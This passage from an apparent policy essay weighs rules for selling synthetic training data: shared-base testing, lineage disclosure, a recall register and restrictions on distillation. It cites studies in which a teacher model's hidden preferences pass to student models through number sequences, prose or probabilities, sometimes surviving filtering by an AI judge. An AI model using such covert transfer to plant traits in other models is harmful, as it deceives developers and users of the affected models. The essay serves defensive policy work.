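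Restrictions would change nothing in the open-weight version, where the licence allows the seller's work. In the closed-teacher version, they might stop the sale or lead the seller to use an open-weight teacher related to the buyer's model. H.R. 8283 would apply only if the seller were foreign. Distillers could conceal their role by using intermediaries in other countries. Foreign researchers might stop releasing free datasets like Alpaca, and small developers would lose a cheap source of data.

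### Should a shared base trigger heavier duties?

Since hidden traits pass most easily between models with a common base, a law could require extra tests only when the seller's and buyer's models share one. The evidence supports this limit well, as long as the product is finished text. Feng and colleagues used a Qwen teacher model with a preference for cats to generate a million number sequences. Qwen students trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of their answers, compared with only a few percent for Llama students. Each setting was run once, though smaller repeated runs showed the same gap. Work by Blank and colleagues helps explain the gap, finding that across ten traits, a steering vector from Qwen or OLMo fitted biased text from its own model better than biased text from the other model.

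The line is less reliable for prose. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model answers ordinary instructions, and its preferences can pass to student models from other families. Subtle clues in the text seem to explain this. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". After a different AI judge filtered the answers, students named Catholicism about half as often.

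The distinction between related and unrelated models fails for sellers that supply the teacher model's probabilities instead of finished text. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

A simple calculation shows what a shared-base rule might miss. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 datasets come from a faulty teacher and 400 of the sales involve a shared base. If a fault passes half the time with a shared base and 3 percent of the time without one, the expected numbers of faulty students are

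Shared base: 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2

No shared base: 600 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.18

Testing only the sales where the teacher and student models share a base would cover 92 percent of the faulty students with 400 tests instead of 1,000. If clues in the prose raised the rate at which traits pass between model families from 3 to 15 percent, coverage would fall to 69 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that the saving depends on traits rarely passing between families.

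A law would also have to define when two models share a base. A shared family name is too broad a test, because when Tang and colleagues paired two sizes of Pythia, only 18 percent of student models outscored every control. Records of starting weights can also be wrong, as the team found that some published Pythia models described as having different starting weights did not in fact have them.

The evidence supports a basic duty to disclose the data's lineage in every sale, and extra tests when the model that generated the data shares a checkpoint with the buyer's model. The buyer would have to disclose its base model to the seller or an auditor, because the seller can't make the comparison alone. A law could treat an unknown base model as shared, so that hiding the lineage never reduces the testing. That would require extra tests for data from closed teacher models, which is usually less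 risky, unless the teacher model's provider confirmed to an auditor that the base models differ.

### A register and recall notices

Tests before sale will miss some faults, so buyers also need to hear about those discovered later. Nobody appears to have proposed a recall register for synthetic data, but software offers a parallel. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* mentions researchers who foresaw a public agency that would check software bills of materials submitted to a common system.

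For each sale, the seller would file the dataset's hash, the teacher model's lineage and the buyer's contact details with a confidential auditor. The buyer would add to this record the models it trained on the data and the companies it supplied. If someone reported a fault, the auditor would repeat the test with new student models and new questions, search for other datasets from the same teacher or its derivatives, and notify the buyers. The notice would need to include the trait, the affected base models and the training method, so that each buyer could check its own model.

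The auditor shouldn't act on a single test. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of every 10,000 sound datasets, and the honest sellers of those datasets would receive damaging notices.

Gaps in the chain would also limit the register. If companies record 80 percent of links, a notice that has to pass through three of them reaches

0.8³ ≈ 51 percent

of the final recipients. Some sellers would ignore the duty, too. Shen and colleagues note that California's privacy agency has had to bring costly cases against data brokers that failed to join the state's register and pay its annual fee.

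In the open-weight version, another customer might discover the fault first, and a notice could reach the buyer before the user asked about painkillers. If the buyer ignored the notice, it would find it hard to argue that it had acted carefully. In the closed-teacher version, if the seller falsely named Qwen3 as the teacher, the buyer would not receive notices about the actual teacher and could receive irrelevant ones about Qwen3.

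Sellers would have more reason to lie in their filings if model providers could obtain the filings and use them to sue over bans on training with model outputs. A law could prohibit that use. Providers would lose little, because they would not have had the evidence without the register.

A cheaper alternative is a public list of faulty teacher models and datasets, identified by hash where possible. Buyers would compare the list with their own records, so no one would need a central file of who bought what. Users of free datasets, who can't be contacted through a register, could check it too. The list would work only if buyers kept records and checked it, and experience with software bills of materials (SBOMs) gives some reason to doubt that they would. A confidential register would be more useful for large commercial sales, where the seller knows the buyer.

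### Objections and replies

Exempting non-commercial supply from the duties addresses most of the objections that open-source developers can raise, which are that volunteers have no budget for tests or lawyers and that new duties would drive useful datasets offline. The exemption shouldn't cover a company that gives away a dataset to promote paid services, or one that sells a repackaged free dataset.

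Data sellers would probably object on trade-secret grounds, as industry groups did to California's AB 2013. One group argued that the law would expose proprietary information and help large incumbents at the expense of start-ups, according to Goodwin (2025). Letting sellers file their instructions and filters under seal with an auditor would address most of the concern about secrecy.

The competition objection is harder to answer. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies without changing how larger ones behave, and duties on sales could have that effect. A large laboratory that distils its own models would escape the rules because it buys no data, even though its teacher and student models are especially likely to share a base model. A small developer that buys data would pay for every test. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by exempting small sales from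 testing and requiring large developers to run the same shared-base tests on data they generate themselves.

### The designs compared

| Design | Proposals so far | Open-weight version | Closed-teacher version | Who pays first | Easiest way around it | Free datasets and small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary records and contracts | Calls for standards and documentation | Reveals the shared base if the buyer insists | Seller can refuse or lie | Seller, a little | Vague entries | No new duty; small buyers may not get a record |
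| Lineage duty | Extension of dataset reporting | Reveals the shared base before payment | Seller must admit the breach, lie or withdraw | Seller, a little | False or catch-all answers | Non-commercial releases exempt; small buyers gain information |
| Testing before sale | Extension of data certification | Probably finds the fault if the test covers medical advice | Data probably passes | Seller, heavily | Removing only the tested traits | "Untested" label; small sellers hit hardest |
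| Liability alone | Extension of AI liability rules | Easier claim against the seller, but causation still hard to prove | Little change | Seller, up to its assets | Selling through a company with little money | Non-commercial releases exempt; insurance may be costly |
| Restrictions on distillation | H.R. 8283 | No change | May stop the sale or push the seller to a related open-weight teacher | Distillers, then users through higher prices | Intermediaries abroad | Fewer free datasets and cheap sources |
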